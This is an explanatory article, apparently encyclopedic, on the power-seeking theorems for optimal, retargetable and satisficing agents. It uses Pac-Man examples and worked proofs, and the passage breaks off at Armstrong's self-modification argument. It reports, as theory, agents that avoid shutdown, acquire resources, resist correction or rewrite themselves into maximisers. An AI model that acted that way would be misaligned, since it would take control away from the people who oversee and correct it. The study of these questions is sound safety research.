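# Power-seeking theorems for satisficing and risk-sensitive agents

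## What do the power-seeking theorems say about optimal agents?

Instrumental convergence is the claim that agents with very different final goals, that is, things they want for their own sake, have reason to pursue the same means, such as survival and resources. A novelist and a round-the-world sailor, for example, can both use money and good health. The claim matters for AI safety because it applies even to machines whose goals nobody knows. If it is right, such a machine will usually get further if it stays switched on and has plenty of resources. The power-seeking theorems turn one version of this claim into mathematics. The computer scientist Alexander Turner and colleagues proved the first of them for optimal agents, meaning agents that always take the best available action for their goal.

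### Drives and convergent means

Omohundro (2008), in *The Basic AI Drives*, argued that sufficiently advanced AI systems of any design will show certain "drives", meaning tendencies that are present unless explicitly counteracted. These include improving themselves, protecting their utility functions (the scoring rules by which they rank outcomes), protecting themselves, and acquiring resources and using them efficiently. For example, a chess-playing robot can't play chess once it is turned off, so being off scores very badly under its utility function and it will act to prevent that, even though nobody told it to survive.

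How broadly the claim applies depends on a theorem from economics. According to Omohundro (2009), in *AGI-08 Talk*, the transcript of a short conference lecture, any agent must behave as if it maximises expected utility, or others can exploit it. Someone who prefers Memphis to New York, New York to Chicago and Chicago to Memphis will travel in circles, using up time and energy without ever ending up better off by their own standards. Omohundro expects a self-improving system to look for such faults in itself and remove them, unless that takes too much effort, until it behaves like the rational agent of economics. The drives towards survival and resources that he describes are therefore those of an agent that maximises expected utility.

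The philosopher Nick Bostrom gave the idea its usual formulation in *The Superintelligent Will* (2012). He holds that some instrumental values are convergent because "their attainment would increase the chances of the agent's goal being realized" across a wide range of final goals and situations, so many intelligent agents are likely to pursue them. He discusses five: self-preservation, keeping one's final goals unchanged, better cognition, better technology, and resources. He avoids the word "drive" because it suggests an inner urge, which people don't have to fill out a tax return even though doing so serves many of their goals.

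Bostrom thinks an agent that cannot easily gather or use resources may not benefit enough from acquiring more to justify the effort, and that rivals of similar strength complicate matters in ways nobody yet fully understands. He is also less worried than Omohundro about exploitation, because an agent that expects to meet no clever bookmakers, or simply refuses to bet, loses little by holding some incoherent beliefs. But a modest goal does not by itself prevent an agent from seeking resources. An expected-utility maximiser that wants exactly 32 paperclips could make them and then keep acquiring resources to check the count repeatedly, as long as checking did not interfere with anything else it valued and no other action had higher expected utility.

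Thorstad (2026), in *Instrumental convergence and power-seeking*, separates two claims that Bostrom's sentence combines. The first is that certain means would help with many goals, and the second is that many agents will pursue those means. Getting from the first to the second requires an account of how agents choose. Turner and colleagues use a simple one, in which the agent does whatever is best for its goal.

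### States, rewards, policies and lotteries

*Optimal Policies Tend To Seek Power* (Turner, Smith and colleagues, 2019; conference version 2021) sets its theorems in a Markov decision process, the standard model of step-by-step choice in reinforcement learning. A state is a full description of the situation at one moment. In each state the agent takes an action, which determines the probability of each possible next state. A reward function represents the agent's goal by giving every state a number. A policy is a rule that names an action for each state.

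The discount rate γ, between 0 and 1, sets how much later rewards count. The agent multiplies a reward t steps ahead by γ^t, so at γ = 0.9 a reward of 1 ten steps away counts for about 0.35. As γ approaches 0, the agent considers only the next state's reward. At γ = 1, Turner and colleagues define the agent's objective as its long-run average reward. The value of a state under a policy is the expected sum of discounted rewards from that state on, and the optimal value is the largest value any policy achieves there.

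Often only the end result matters. An outcome lottery is a probability distribution over outcomes that an agent can bring about. The simplest case is a sure outcome. The expected utility of a lottery is the average utility of its outcomes, weighted by their probabilities.

An agent can maximise expected utility and still dislike risk. Suppose it can choose between $40 for sure and an even chance of $100 or nothing. If its utility is the number of dollars, the gamble's expected utility is 0.5 × 100 = 50, which beats 40, so it gambles. If its utility is the square root of the number of dollars, the gamble's expected utility is 0.5 × 10 = 5 and the utility of the sure $40 is about 6.3, so it takes the $40. This second agent would prefer any sure sum above $25 to the gamble. The square root is concave, meaning each extra dollar adds less utility than the last. The first hundred dollars add 10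 units of utility, and the next hundred add only about 4.1. An agent whose utility is concave in resources is risk-averse in resources.

### How the theorems measure power

Turner and colleagues start from a view of power found in philosophy, on which power is the ability to achieve a range of goals. Control over other people does not appear in their definition. They write the formal quantity in capitals, and for a state s, a discount rate γ and a probability distribution D over reward functions it is

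POWER(s, γ) = ((1 − γ) / γ) × E[ V*(s, γ) − R(s) ]

Here V*(s, γ) is the optimal value of s for the reward function R, or how well an agent starting in s could do at that goal if it acted perfectly. The formula subtracts R(s), the reward for the state the agent already occupies, because the agent can't control where it starts. The E is an average over reward functions drawn from D. The agent knows its own goal, but averaging measures how good a position s would be across many goals. The discounted weights on all steps after the present one add up to γ/(1 − γ), which is 9 when γ = 0.9 and grows without limit as γ approaches 1. The factor in front is the inverse of this sum, so it turns the total into an average reward per step.

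Suppose each state's reward is drawn independently and uniformly from between 0 and 1. In a dead end, which the agent can never leave, it collects the same reward forever, and POWER is 1/2. If the agent can either stay where it is or move to a neighbouring state and stay there, it gets the higher of two rewards, and POWER is 2/3. If it must instead return immediately from the neighbouring state, it can collect the neighbour's reward at most every other step, and POWER is about 0.58 when γ is close to 1.

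These figures depend on the distribution. If D puts all its weight on the reward function that gives reward 1 in the dead end and 0 everywhere else, the dead end has the highest POWER of any state. Turner and colleagues therefore compare the power of two states by counting over the ways to reassign reward among states, so that the comparison doesn't rely on one favoured guess about the agent's goals.

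### Orbits and the Pac-Man case

The orbit of a reward function is the set of reward functions you get by reassigning its rewards among the states. A distribution over reward functions has an orbit in the same way. A statement such as "Right is better than Left" holds for most of an orbit if at least as many of its members make Right strictly better as make Left strictly better. In the 2021 paper, a claim about "most" reward functions has to hold for most of each orbit separately.

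*Parametrically Retargetable Decision-Makers Tend To Seek Power* (Turner and Tadepalli, 2022) gives a small example. Pac-Man stands next to a ghost. If he goes left, he dies at once. If he goes right, he can end the game with a cherry or an apple. If these are the only three outcomes, the values 10, 5 and 0 can be assigned to them in six ways.

| Death | Cherry | Apple | Best outcome | Best direction |
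|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 5 | 0 | Death | Left |
| 10 | 0 | 5 | Death | Left |
| 5 | 10 | 0 | Cherry | Right |
| 0 | 10 | 5 | Cherry | Right |
| 5 | 0 | 10 | Apple | Right |
| 0 | 5 | 10 | Apple | Right |

Four of the six assignments favour survival. Each assignment that gives death the highest value can be turned into two that favour survival, by swapping death's value with the cherry's or the apple's. This holds for any three different values. If some values are equal, the orbit is smaller but the result still holds. The values 10, 0 and 0 have three distinct arrangements, two of which favour survival. The values 10, 10 and 0 also have three, of which one favours survival and two are ties. If Pac-Man could survive in 99 different ways, and all the outcomes had different values, 99 out of every 100 assignments would favour survival.

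Pac-Man also has more power when he is alive, as measured by POWER. If rewards are drawn uniformly at random and only the long run matters, his POWER is 2/3 while he can still choose between the cherry and the apple, and 1/2 once he is dead.

The 2021 definition of "most" guarantees only that at least as many reward functions favor survival as oppose it. The stronger ratio, here two to one, comes from Turner and Tadepalli, who trace it to retargetability, a property that decision rules other than optimal choice can also have.

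### The two main results

Actions seldom lead to a simple choice among guaranteed outcomes, so the general theorems compare the options an agent has after each action. An option here is a record of how much discounted time a policy spends in each state. Set A of options contains a copy of set B if some relabelling that swaps states in pairs turns B into a subset of A.

Turner and colleagues prove that if one state's options contain a copy of a second state's options, then at every discount rate the first state has at least as much POWER as the second for most of every orbit. The copy may leave out options that are not uniquely best for any goal. If the first state also has an option outside the copy that is uniquely best for some goal, the reverse statement fails, so the first state sometimes has strictly more POWER.

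Their other main result is that if the options that follow one action contain a copy of the options that follow another, the first action tends to lead to more POWER and also tends to be optimal. The proof swaps rewards between states. Call the actions Left and Right, and suppose that a pairing of states maps every option after Left to some option after Right. Suppose also that the best option after Left is worth 10 and no option after Right is worth more than 8. If the rewards are exchanged within each pair of states, Right is worth at least 10, because it contains a copy of the old best option. Left is worth at most 8, because each of its options now earns what its partner after Right used to earn. The exchange therefore turns a reward function that favours Left into one that favours Right. It never turns two different reward functions into the same one, because repeating it restores the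 original. Hence at least as many versions of the reward function favour Right as favour Left.

The full statement has side conditions. For the claim about POWER, the poorer action must not lead back to the starting state. For the claim about optimality, the two actions compared must be the agent's only way to reach the states in question, since swapping rewards could otherwise change the value of a third action.

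Exact copies are rare in realistic environments because the timing of every step has to match. Turner and colleagues therefore prove a further theorem for γ = 1, where the agent cares only about the states it keeps visiting in the long run. The theorem compares sets of possible long-run patterns of visits, and agents tend to end up in the larger set, so they tend not to stay forever in any particular state if they can reach others where they could also stay. A robot that maximises average reward will probably not idle permanently in one particular spot in a room, though it may pass through. But a robot that enters shutdown cannot leave, so most versions of a reward function lead it to avoid shutdown altogether if it has other places to settle.

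However, the action that leads to more POWER is not always optimal for most goals. Turner and colleagues describe a small environment in which going north leads to a state with a POWER of 3/4 and going north-east leads to one with 2/3, yet north is optimal for only a third of uniformly drawn reward functions and north-east for two thirds. This can happen because POWER is an average, so a few goals for which a state is extremely useful can raise it, whereas the share of goals for which an action is optimal depends only on which action is best for each goal.

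### What the theorems assume

The environment has a finite number of states, and the agent always sees which one it is in. Turner and colleagues point out that many real tasks are only partially observable.

The agent also has to know how the environment works, or at least act as if it did. Turner and colleagues give the example of a lottery. Some policy has you pick the winning ticket, but it would be odd to conclude that you have the power to win. They also describe an environment with five final states, two of which the agent can reach only by choosing one exact action out of an astronomically large number. With uniform rewards, an agent that knows nothing and acts at random has an effective POWER of 1/2 at the start. One that can find the three easy states has 3/4, and one with complete knowledge has 5/6. For the agent that knows only the easy states, the room containing two of them gives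 more power in practice, although the room with the hard-to-reach states has more POWER by the definition.

The assumption that agents choose optimally is the one that most obviously fails for trained systems. Turner and colleagues themselves say that learned policies are rarely optimal in complex environments.

The theorems also require symmetry. The swap works only if a relabelling fits one set of options inside another, and irregular chance events can prevent this. Turner and colleagues expect the condition to hold most often when choices have irreversible consequences. Death or shutdown is the clearest example, since a single inescapable state is easy to map into almost any larger set of options.

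In the 2021 paper, Turner and colleagues only conjecture that optimal agents who look far ahead tend to accumulate resources at the expense of others, and they say they have not proved that superintelligent AI agents will seek power. Turner goes further in his doctoral thesis, *On Avoiding Power-Seeking by Artificial Intelligence* (2022), where he takes the theorems to suggest that an intelligent agent would very probably resist correction. Moving from "most reassignments" to "very probably" requires assuming that the goals an agent actually acquires are spread roughly evenly over the orbit, which critics dispute. Turner and colleagues acknowledge in a footnote to the 2021 paper that some versions of a reward function may be more likely than others, and they note that designers usually try to specify a good one.

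## Why does the result not depend on optimality?

The proof for optimal agents swaps rewards between states, which moves the agent's choice from one set of options to the other. The proof uses optimality only to guarantee this move. Turner and Tadepalli show that the same result holds for any decision rule whose choice moves in this way, even if the agent pursues its goal badly or has no goal. They call such rules retargetable.

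### Retargetable rules

The function f(X | θ) gives the probability that an agent picks something from the set X, where the parameter θ determines how the agent chooses. This parameter is usually a utility function, but it doesn't have to be. Turner and Tadepalli describe a rule in which θ is a number from 1 to 6, and Pac-Man dies if θ is 1 and survives otherwise. The six numbers form a single orbit, and five of them lead to survival.

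Let A be the smaller set of outcomes, such as death, and B the larger one, such as the cherry and the apple. A rule is simply retargetable from A to B if a single permutation turns every parameter that makes A more probable than B into one that makes B more probable than A. For a Pac-Man who maximises utility, swapping the values of death and the cherry does this. If a rule is simply retargetable, then in every orbit at least as many parameters make B more probable than A as make A more probable than B.

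To get a ratio of n to one, a rule has to be n-fold retargetable. This means that for each orbit we can choose n permutations that meet three conditions whenever we apply them to parameters that favour A:

1. Each permutation turns the parameter into one that favours B.
2. The new parameter is still an allowed one.
3. Two different permutations never produce the same new parameter, even if they start from different old ones.

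The second condition matters when only some parameters are possible. If death had the highest value under every utility function Pac-Man could have, each swap would produce a function he could not have, and he would never choose to survive.

The third condition prevents double counting. In one of Turner and Tadepalli's examples, death, the cherry and the apple receive the values 1, 2 and 3 in some order, and an artificial rule favours death for three of the six orders. The table lists those three orders and the effect of each swap, with values written as (death, cherry, apple).

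| Order that favours death | After swapping death and cherry | After swapping death and apple |
|---|---|---|
| 1, 3, 2 | 3, 1, 2 | 2, 3, 1 |
| 2, 1, 3 | 1, 2, 3 | 3, 1, 2 |
| 3, 2, 1 | 2, 3, 1 | 1, 2, 3 |

Every swap produces an order that favours survival, so the first condition holds with two permutations. But the six results include only three different orders, each appearing twice, so half of the orbit favours death and the ratio is one to one instead of two to one.

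### The counting proof

The central theorem is that if a rule is n-fold retargetable from A to B, then in every orbit at least n times as many parameters favour B as favour A.

To prove it, let *a* be the number of parameters in an orbit that favour A, and *b* the number that favour B. Applying the first permutation to the *a* parameters that favour A gives *a* results, which are all different because a permutation can be undone. By the first two conditions, these results are all allowed parameters that favour B. Doing the same with each of the other permutations gives *n* batches of *a* parameters in total. By the third condition, no parameter appears in two batches, so the batches contain *n* × *a* different parameters that favour B, and *b* is at least *n* × *a*. For a utility-maximising Pac-Man with values 10, 5 and 0, *a* is 2 and *n* is 2, and the two batches contain all four assignments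 that favour survival.

The theorem also gives a minimum share of the orbit for which B is at least as probable as A. If t parameters make A and B equally probable, the orbit has a + b + t members. Since b is at least n × a, the orbit has at least (n + 1) × a members, so at most 1/(n + 1) of them favour A. B is at least as probable as A for the rest, which make up at least n/(n + 1) of the orbit. This share is at least 2/3 with two permutations and at least 99% with 99.

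This share includes ties, such as the two that a maximising Pac-Man faces with the values 10, 10 and 0.

The proof doesn't use states, rewards or maximisation, so it doesn't need the earlier theorems' assumptions that the environment is finite and fully observable. However, Turner and Tadepalli say they do not yet see how to apply the theorem to partially observable environments with infinitely many states.

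One might expect to be able to use such comparisons to rank several options, but they can go round in a circle. Suppose a rule has three possible settings, which form one orbit, and chooses among options X, Y and Z with these probabilities:

| Setting | X | Y | Z |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1/6 | 3/6 | 2/6 |
| 2 | 2/6 | 1/6 | 3/6 |
| 3 | 3/6 | 2/6 | 1/6 |

X is more probable than Y in two of the three settings, Y is more probable than Z in two, and Z is more probable than X in two. So "favoured by most of the orbit" compares two sets, and does not by itself identify a favourite among three or more.

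### Copies of a set of options

Checking the three conditions for every rule separately would be laborious. Turner and Tadepalli replace most of this work with a condition on the options. They write C for the set of all outcome lotteries the agent can bring about.

The set B contains n copies of A if n relabellings, each swapping outcomes in pairs, turn A into parts of B. Each relabelling must also leave the copies made by the others unchanged. In the Pac-Man case, swapping death with the cherry turns {death} into {cherry} and leaves {apple} unchanged, while swapping death with the apple turns {death} into {apple} and leaves {cherry} unchanged. So {cherry, apple} contains two copies of {death}.

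An agent can have more options on one side and still prefer the other side for most assignments of values. Suppose that Pac-Man dies if he goes left and finds two machines if he goes right. One machine gives him a cherry with probability 0.3 and an apple with probability 0.7, and the other reverses these chances. He has two options on the right and only one on the left, but no relabelling of the outcomes turns certain death into a gamble between two fruits. Suppose also that the three outcomes are worth 10, 9 and 0 in some order. If death is worth 10, he prefers it to either machine. If death is worth 9, the better machine is worth 0.7 × 10 = 7, so he still prefers death. A maximiser therefore chooses death for four of the six assignments.

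The relabellings must also leave the whole menu C unchanged, because a third option can otherwise affect how often an agent chooses each of the other two. Suppose Pac-Man can have a cherry, an apple, or a coin flip between an apple and death. Swapping the cherry and the apple turns {cherry} into {apple} and back again, but it also turns the coin flip into one between a cherry and death, which is not on the menu. A maximiser therefore need not choose the two fruits equally often. Across the six ways to assign the values 10, 9 and 0 to the cherry, the apple and death, it chooses the cherry three times, the apple twice and the coin flip once. It chooses the coin flip when the cherry is worth 0, the apple 9 and death 10, because the flip is then worth 9.5.

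The theorem's bound depends only on the number of whole copies of A in B. If A consists of two sure outcomes and B of three others, B contains one copy of A with one outcome left over, so the theorem guarantees only that B wins at least as often as A. For a maximiser who values all five outcomes differently, the best outcome is in B for three out of every five assignments of values to outcomes, so B wins 3/2 times as often as A. Turner and Tadepalli conjecture, but have not proved, that fractional ratios of this kind hold in general.

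### Rules that depend only on expected utility

Turner and Tadepalli then prove a theorem about every rule under which the probability of picking from a set depends only on the number of options in the set and in the menu, and on their expected utilities. If B contains n copies of A, and the relabellings leave the menu unchanged, then for every utility function, at least n times as many of its reassignments favour B as favour A.

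The proof uses the fact that expected utility stays the same if we swap two outcomes in a lottery and also swap their values. Suppose a lottery gives a cherry, worth 10, with probability 0.6 and death, worth 5, with probability 0.4. Its expected utility is 0.6 × 10 + 0.4 × 5 = 8. After both swaps, the lottery gives death with probability 0.6, but death is now worth 10, so the expected utility is still 8. A rule that depends only on expected utilities is therefore invariant under relabelling, meaning that its choice probabilities stay the same when we make both swaps.

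Suppose A is more probable than B under some utility function, and we exchange that function's values according to one of the n relabellings. Because the rule is invariant, A's copy inside B now has A's old probability, so B's new probability is at least A's old one. A now has the copy's old probability, which was no greater than B's old probability. Since A used to be more probable than B, B is now more probable than A. This is the first condition for retargetability. The second holds because the theorem allows every utility function.

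To check the third condition, suppose it fails. Then there are two utility functions u and v that both favour A, and two different relabellings that turn u and v, respectively, into the same function w. The second relabelling sends A to a copy that is as probable under w as A is under v. The first relabelling leaves this copy unchanged, so the copy is equally probable under u and w. The copy is part of B, which is less probable than A under u, so A is less probable under v than under u. The same reasoning with u and v exchanged shows that A is less probable under u than under v, a contradiction.

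The proof uses expected utility only to guarantee invariance under these relabellings. The theorem also holds for any other rule that is invariant under them and gives a set at least as much probability as any of its parts.

### Minimisers, noisy choosers and random pickers

The theorem covers some clearly irrational agents. The table below gives the probability that Pac-Man survives under several rules when the outcomes are worth 10, 5 and 0. Each column covers two of the six assignments, because swapping the values of the two fruits doesn't change his chance of survival. The first Boltzmann row comes from Turner and Tadepalli, and the other probabilities follow from the definitions of the rules.

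| Rule | Death worth 10 | Death worth 5 | Death worth 0 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Maximise utility | 0 | 1 | 1 |
| Minimise utility | 1 | 1 | 0 |
| Boltzmann, temperature 1 | 0.007 | 0.993 | 1.000 |
| Boltzmann, temperature 20 | 0.58 | 0.67 | 0.75 |
| Best of two random draws | 0.44 | 0.67 | 0.89 |
| Pick an outcome at random | 0.67 | 0.67 | 0.67 |
| Always pick death | 0 | 0 | 0 |

A minimiser picks the outcome with the lowest expected utility. This is the same as maximising the negative of the utility function, so the same counting applies. A minimising Pac-Man dies only when death has the lowest utility, which happens in two of the six assignments.

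A Boltzmann-rational agent usually picks good options but sometimes makes mistakes. It chooses each option with probability proportional to exp(U/T), where U is the option's expected utility and the temperature T sets how random the choice is. At temperature 1, the agent behaves almost like a maximiser and favours survival for four of the six assignments. At temperature 20, it favours survival for all six, because the randomness makes the three outcomes almost equally probable and two of them involve survival.

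A best-of-k agent draws k options at random from the menu, with repeats allowed, and takes the best of them. With two draws, it ends up with the best of the three outcomes with probability 5/9, the middle one with probability 3/9, and the worst one with probability 1/9. Like a maximiser, it therefore favours death only if death is the best outcome. With one draw, it picks an outcome at random, so it survives with probability 2/3 whatever its utility function is, and no assignment of utilities makes it favour death.

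These cases also show how modest the conclusion is. The theorem compares the probabilities of A and B, but it sets no minimum on the probability of B in any single case or on the gap between the two. At temperature 20, an agent that values death most dies 42% of the time, yet that assignment counts as favouring survival. An agent also doesn't need to want power to satisfy the theorem. The random picker keeps its options open only in the sense that most outcomes it might pick require it to stay alive.

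Picking an outcome at random is also different from acting at random. Turner and Tadepalli compare the first to driving to a randomly chosen destination and the second to turning the steering wheel at random. A Pac-Man player who presses random buttons will probably die early, because reaching most of the later outcomes takes a long series of sensible moves. In the model, the random picker in the table can carry out whatever it picks, so it avoids this problem.

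It therefore matters whether an agent's parameter assigns values to outcomes or to actions. Turner and Tadepalli consider a point in a video game where only one of five moves keeps the player alive. If the parameter values each move for its own sake, the four fatal moves form the larger set, and most assignments lead to death. If it values what happens later, staying alive leads to the larger set of outcomes, and most assignments lead to survival.

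Turner and Tadepalli use the last rule in the table as a contrast. It picks death whatever the parameter is, so permuting the parameter can't change the choice, and the rule is not retargetable. It isn't invariant under relabelling either. If we swap death and the cherry, together with their values, a maximiser that picked death now picks the cherry, but this rule still picks death. The larger set still contains two copies of the smaller one, but that has no effect on a rule that depends on an outcome's label instead of its value.

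### Turner's reading

Turner takes these results to mean that agents based on expected utility are dangerous mainly because they can easily end up directed at the wrong outcomes, rather than because they maximise too hard. Suppose that B is the set of outcomes an agent can reach only by first gaining power, that most of these outcomes are bad for people, and that B contains a large number n of copies of the set of outcomes that need no power. Then for every utility function that leads the agent to favour an outcome that needs no power, at least n versions with the same utilities reassigned among the outcomes lead it to favour gaining power. The same bound holds if the agent minimises utility, chooses noisily, or picks the plan whose expected utility is closest to some target.

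The theorem also applies to combinations of such rules. An agent that tosses a coin to decide whether to maximise or to choose noisily, for example, still bases its choices only on expected utilities. The theorem also covers two less ambitious kinds of agent that some people hoped would be safer. These are satisficers, which accept any option above a threshold, and quantilizers, which draw at random from the best options, provided that the quantilizer starts from a uniform distribution over the menu.

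As with optimal agents, how worrying the count is depends on which versions of a utility function are likely. Turner accepts that designers could avoid the result if they knew enough about the objective they would specify to rule out most versions that lead to power. They could also use a decision rule with a built-in bias towards outcomes that need no power. His example is imitation learning, which trains a system to copy demonstrated behaviour. Changing the values of outcomes doesn't redirect such a system, and if the demonstrators don't seize power, it has little tendency to do so.

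Such a bias makes an AI system less useful, because a system that people can direct towards many different tasks is more useful than one that can only do what someone has already shown it. Turner and Tadepalli expect more capable training methods to usually be more retargetable for the same reason, so developers who want generally useful systems will also tend to want retargetability, the property the theorems rely on.

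## Do satisficers tend to seek power?

The economist Herbert Simon developed the idea of satisficing, or settling for an option that is good enough, in two papers published in 1955 and 1956. He proposed it as a more realistic account of choice than maximisation. He argued that people and animals rarely have the knowledge or time to compare all their options, so they consider them one at a time and stop at the first that meets their standard. Someone selling a house might set a minimum price and take the first offer that reaches it, without waiting to see whether a better one comes.

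Satisficers, as Turner and Tadepalli define them, fall under the same theorem as maximisers, even though an agent that only has to make 100 paperclips has no obvious use for the world's steel supply.

### A threshold without a search

Turner and Tadepalli cite Simon's 1956 paper, but their satisficer doesn't search. It considers the whole menu C at once and picks uniformly at random among the lotteries whose expected utility is at least t. The probability that it picks something from the set X is therefore

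Satisfice_t(X, C | u) = (number of lotteries in X with expected utility at least t) / (number of lotteries in C with expected utility at least t)

If nothing on the menu reaches t, they set this probability to 0.

This agent behaves like Simon's agent if Simon's goes through its options in random order, because each acceptable option is then equally likely to be the first acceptable one it reaches. The two can behave differently if the order is fixed, for instance because Simon's agent always considers its present situation before anything new.

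The general theorem covers this rule because the numerator and denominator both count how many expected utilities reach t. So under the same conditions on the menu, the n-to-one ratio holds for a satisficer at every threshold. The result also holds if the agent's utility function is random, in which case the orbit consists of the relabelled versions of the function's probability distribution.

The proof still holds when nothing reaches the threshold, because A and B then both have probability 0 and the theorem doesn't count ties. The theorem therefore holds even for a satisficer whose threshold is so high that it never chooses anything.

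### Three thresholds in the Pac-Man case

Suppose again that death, the cherry and the apple are worth 10, 5 and 0 in some order, and that Pac-Man accepts anything worth at least 3. He then accepts the outcomes worth 10 and 5. In the two assignments where death is worth 0, he accepts only the fruits and survives for certain. In the other four, he accepts death and one fruit, so he is as likely to die as to survive. No assignment makes death more likely than survival.

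The table shows Pac-Man's chance of survival at this threshold and two others. At t = 7 only the best outcome is acceptable, so he behaves like a maximiser. At t = 0 every outcome is acceptable, so he picks at random.

| Threshold | Death worth 10 | Death worth 5 | Death worth 0 | Average | Favour survival / tie / favour death |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| t = 0 | 2/3 | 2/3 | 2/3 | 2/3 | 6 / 0 / 0 |
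| t = 3 | 1/2 | 1/2 | 1 | 2/3 | 2 / 4 / 0 |
| t = 7 | 0 | 1 | 1 | 2/3 | 4 / 0 / 2 |

Turner and Tadepalli illustrate the result with a satisficer at t = 3, alongside a maximiser, a minimiser and a Boltzmann-rational agent. They state in the caption that two thirds of the assignments strictly favour survival under each rule. That is correct for the other three, but their own figures for the satisficer show two strict cases out of six. The theorem still holds because it requires only that at least twice as many assignments favour survival as favour death, and here two favour survival and none favour death. The guaranteed share of two thirds includes ties, and at t = 3 all six assignments make survival at least as likely as death.

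The count of favourable assignments falls from six to two as the threshold rises from 0 to 3, then increases to four at 7. With more outcomes, a satisficer can also look more drawn to survival than a maximiser by this count. When Pac-Man has 99 ways to survive, for example, a maximiser favours death in one of every 100 assignments. A satisficer that accepts the two best outcomes finds death acceptable in two of every 100, but each of those is a tie. If it accepts the three best or more, survival is likelier in every assignment, because at least two of the acceptable outcomes always involve staying alive.

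But his average chance of dying is 1% in all these cases. For example, if he accepts any of the best ten outcomes, death is among them in 10% of assignments, and he then picks it with probability 1/10.

### Why the average stays the same

Turner and Tadepalli don't remark on this constant average, but a short derivation, not in their paper, explains it. Suppose an agent chooses among d sure outcomes, all with different values, and its rule is invariant under relabelling. The chance that it picks an outcome can then depend on how that outcome's value compares with the others, but not on which outcome it is. Let w₁ be the probability that the agent picks the best outcome, w₂ the second best, and so on down to w_d. These probabilities add up to 1 if the agent always picks something.

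There are d! ways to assign the values to the outcomes. Any given outcome is the best in 1/d of them, the second best in another 1/d, and so on. Its average chance of being the agent's choice is therefore

(w₁ + w₂ + … + w_d) / d = 1/d

A set of k outcomes then has an average chance of k/d, whatever the weights are. In the Pac-Man case, the weights at t = 0 are all 1/3; at t = 3 they are 1/2, 1/2 and 0; and at t = 7 they are 1, 0 and 0. They add up to 1 each time, and survival covers two of the three outcomes, so its average chance is 2/3 in all three cases.

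The weights can depend on the values, as they do for a Boltzmann-rational agent, because every assignment uses the same list of values. Some values can also be equal, because going through all d! assignments then counts each distinct version of the utility function the same number of times, so the average over the orbit doesn't change. The average chance of survival is therefore also exactly 2/3 for the minimiser, the best-of-two agent and the random picker.

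So when an agent chooses among sure outcomes, the two-thirds figure depends on which outcomes are available, and it would be the same if the agent maximised, minimised or chose at random. The theorem therefore doesn't support the hope that a threshold makes an agent less likely, on average, to end up with an outcome that requires power. But it also doesn't show that satisficers are especially drawn to such outcomes.

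The threshold does change how closely the agent's choice follows its goal. If death is worth 10, Pac-Man never survives at t = 7, survives half the time at t = 3 and survives two thirds of the time at t = 0. If designers have given some harmless outcome the highest value, a maximiser will choose it, and a satisficer becomes less likely to choose it as its threshold falls. If the harmless outcome has the lowest value instead, a maximiser never chooses it, while a satisficer with a low enough threshold sometimes will. Whether a threshold helps therefore depends on which goals the agent is likely to have, so we can't tell from an average that counts all assignments equally.

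The derivation also requires that any outcome on the menu can be swapped with any other. Lotteries can break this symmetry, as they do on the earlier menu of certain death and two fruit machines, so the theorem offers no guarantee there. The outcomes on that menu are worth 10, 9 and 0 in some order. At t = 8 Pac-Man survives only if death is worth 0, just as a maximiser would, so his chance of survival, averaged over the possible orders, is 1/3. It rises to 2/3 at t = 5 and to 7/9 at t = 2, because more of the gambles meet a lower threshold.

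### Keeping the status quo when it is good enough

The satisficer in the theorem has no preference among acceptable options, including leaving things as they are. Suppose an agent can keep the status quo, which needs no power, or gain power and use it to bring about one of two other outcomes, X or Y. The three outcomes are worth 10, 5 and 0 in some order. This is the Pac-Man case with the status quo in place of death, so a satisficer that picks at random gains power with an average probability of 2/3.

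Under a different rule, the agent keeps the status quo if it meets the threshold and otherwise picks at random among the other acceptable outcomes. At t = 3, the status quo is good enough when it is worth 10 or 5, so the agent declines power in four of the six assignments. The threshold now also affects the average.

| Threshold | Assignments in which the status-quo-first agent gains power | Average chance that the random satisficer gains power |
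|---|---|---|
| t = 0 | 0 of 6 | 2/3 |
| t = 3 | 2 of 6 | 2/3 |
| t = 7 | 4 of 6 | 2/3 |

At t = 3 the theorem's conclusion is false for this agent, so one of the theorem's conditions must fail. The first condition for retargetability fails, which requires each permutation to turn every utility function that favours the status quo into one that favours gaining power. Suppose the status quo is worth 10, X is worth 5 and Y is worth 0. Swapping the values of the status quo and X leaves the status quo worth 5, which is still good enough, so the agent stays there. Four of the six assignments of these values favour the status quo and two favour power. A permutation never turns two different assignments into the same one, so no permutation can send all four into those two. The second condition still holds, because every reassignment is an allowed utility function.

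This is because the rule isn't invariant under relabelling. It keeps the status quo when the status quo is worth 5 and X is worth 10. If labels didn't matter, it would choose X when those values were swapped, but it keeps the status quo then too. Its choice therefore depends on which option is already in place, not only on expected utility. Unlike the rule that always picks death, though, it still depends on the agent's goal, and the agent will gain power if the status quo is worth 0.

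The opposite bias wouldn't help. An agent that gains power whenever this leads to a good enough outcome would gain it in all six assignments at t = 3, since X or Y is always worth at least 5. No assignment favours the status quo, so there is nothing to retarget and the theorem holds trivially.

Simon's agent can be biased toward or against the status quo, depending on the order in which it searches. At t = 3, it keeps the status quo in four of the six assignments if it considers the status quo first, in two if it considers it between X and Y, and in none if it considers it last. The average over the three positions is two in six, which is also the random satisficer's chance of keeping the status quo. Turner and Tadepalli model satisficers as choosing uniformly among acceptable lotteries, which in effect assumes that nothing about the agent makes it consider one kind of option before another.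 This may well be false for a designed machine, and its designers may have some control over the search order.

The status quo gives more protection when it is more likely to be good enough. With 100 sure outcomes of different values, an agent that accepts the best half keeps the status quo in half of the assignments, whereas a satisficer that picks at random among acceptable outcomes keeps it with an average probability of 1%. If the agent accepts only the best five, it keeps the status quo in 5% of assignments.

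Real tasks may make this worse, because people usually give a machine a task when they want something to change. If its utility function reflects the task, doing nothing will often fall short of the threshold, and the agent will then choose among the remaining options as any other satisficer would. A more useful design would go through plans in order of how much power they require, starting with the least. It would need a workable measure of power and a threshold low enough for some modest plan to reach.

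### Would a satisficer turn itself into a maximiser?

The discussion so far has assumed that the satisficer's decision rule is fixed. Stuart Armstrong, an AI safety researcher, argued in *Satisficers want to become maximisers* (2011) that an agent able to rewrite itself might not keep such a rule. His satisficer is content once its expected utility reaches a target. If its utility is the number of paperclips and its target is nine, it is content once it is 90% sure that it has built ten. It doesn't try to fill the universe with paperclips or repeatedly count the ones it has.

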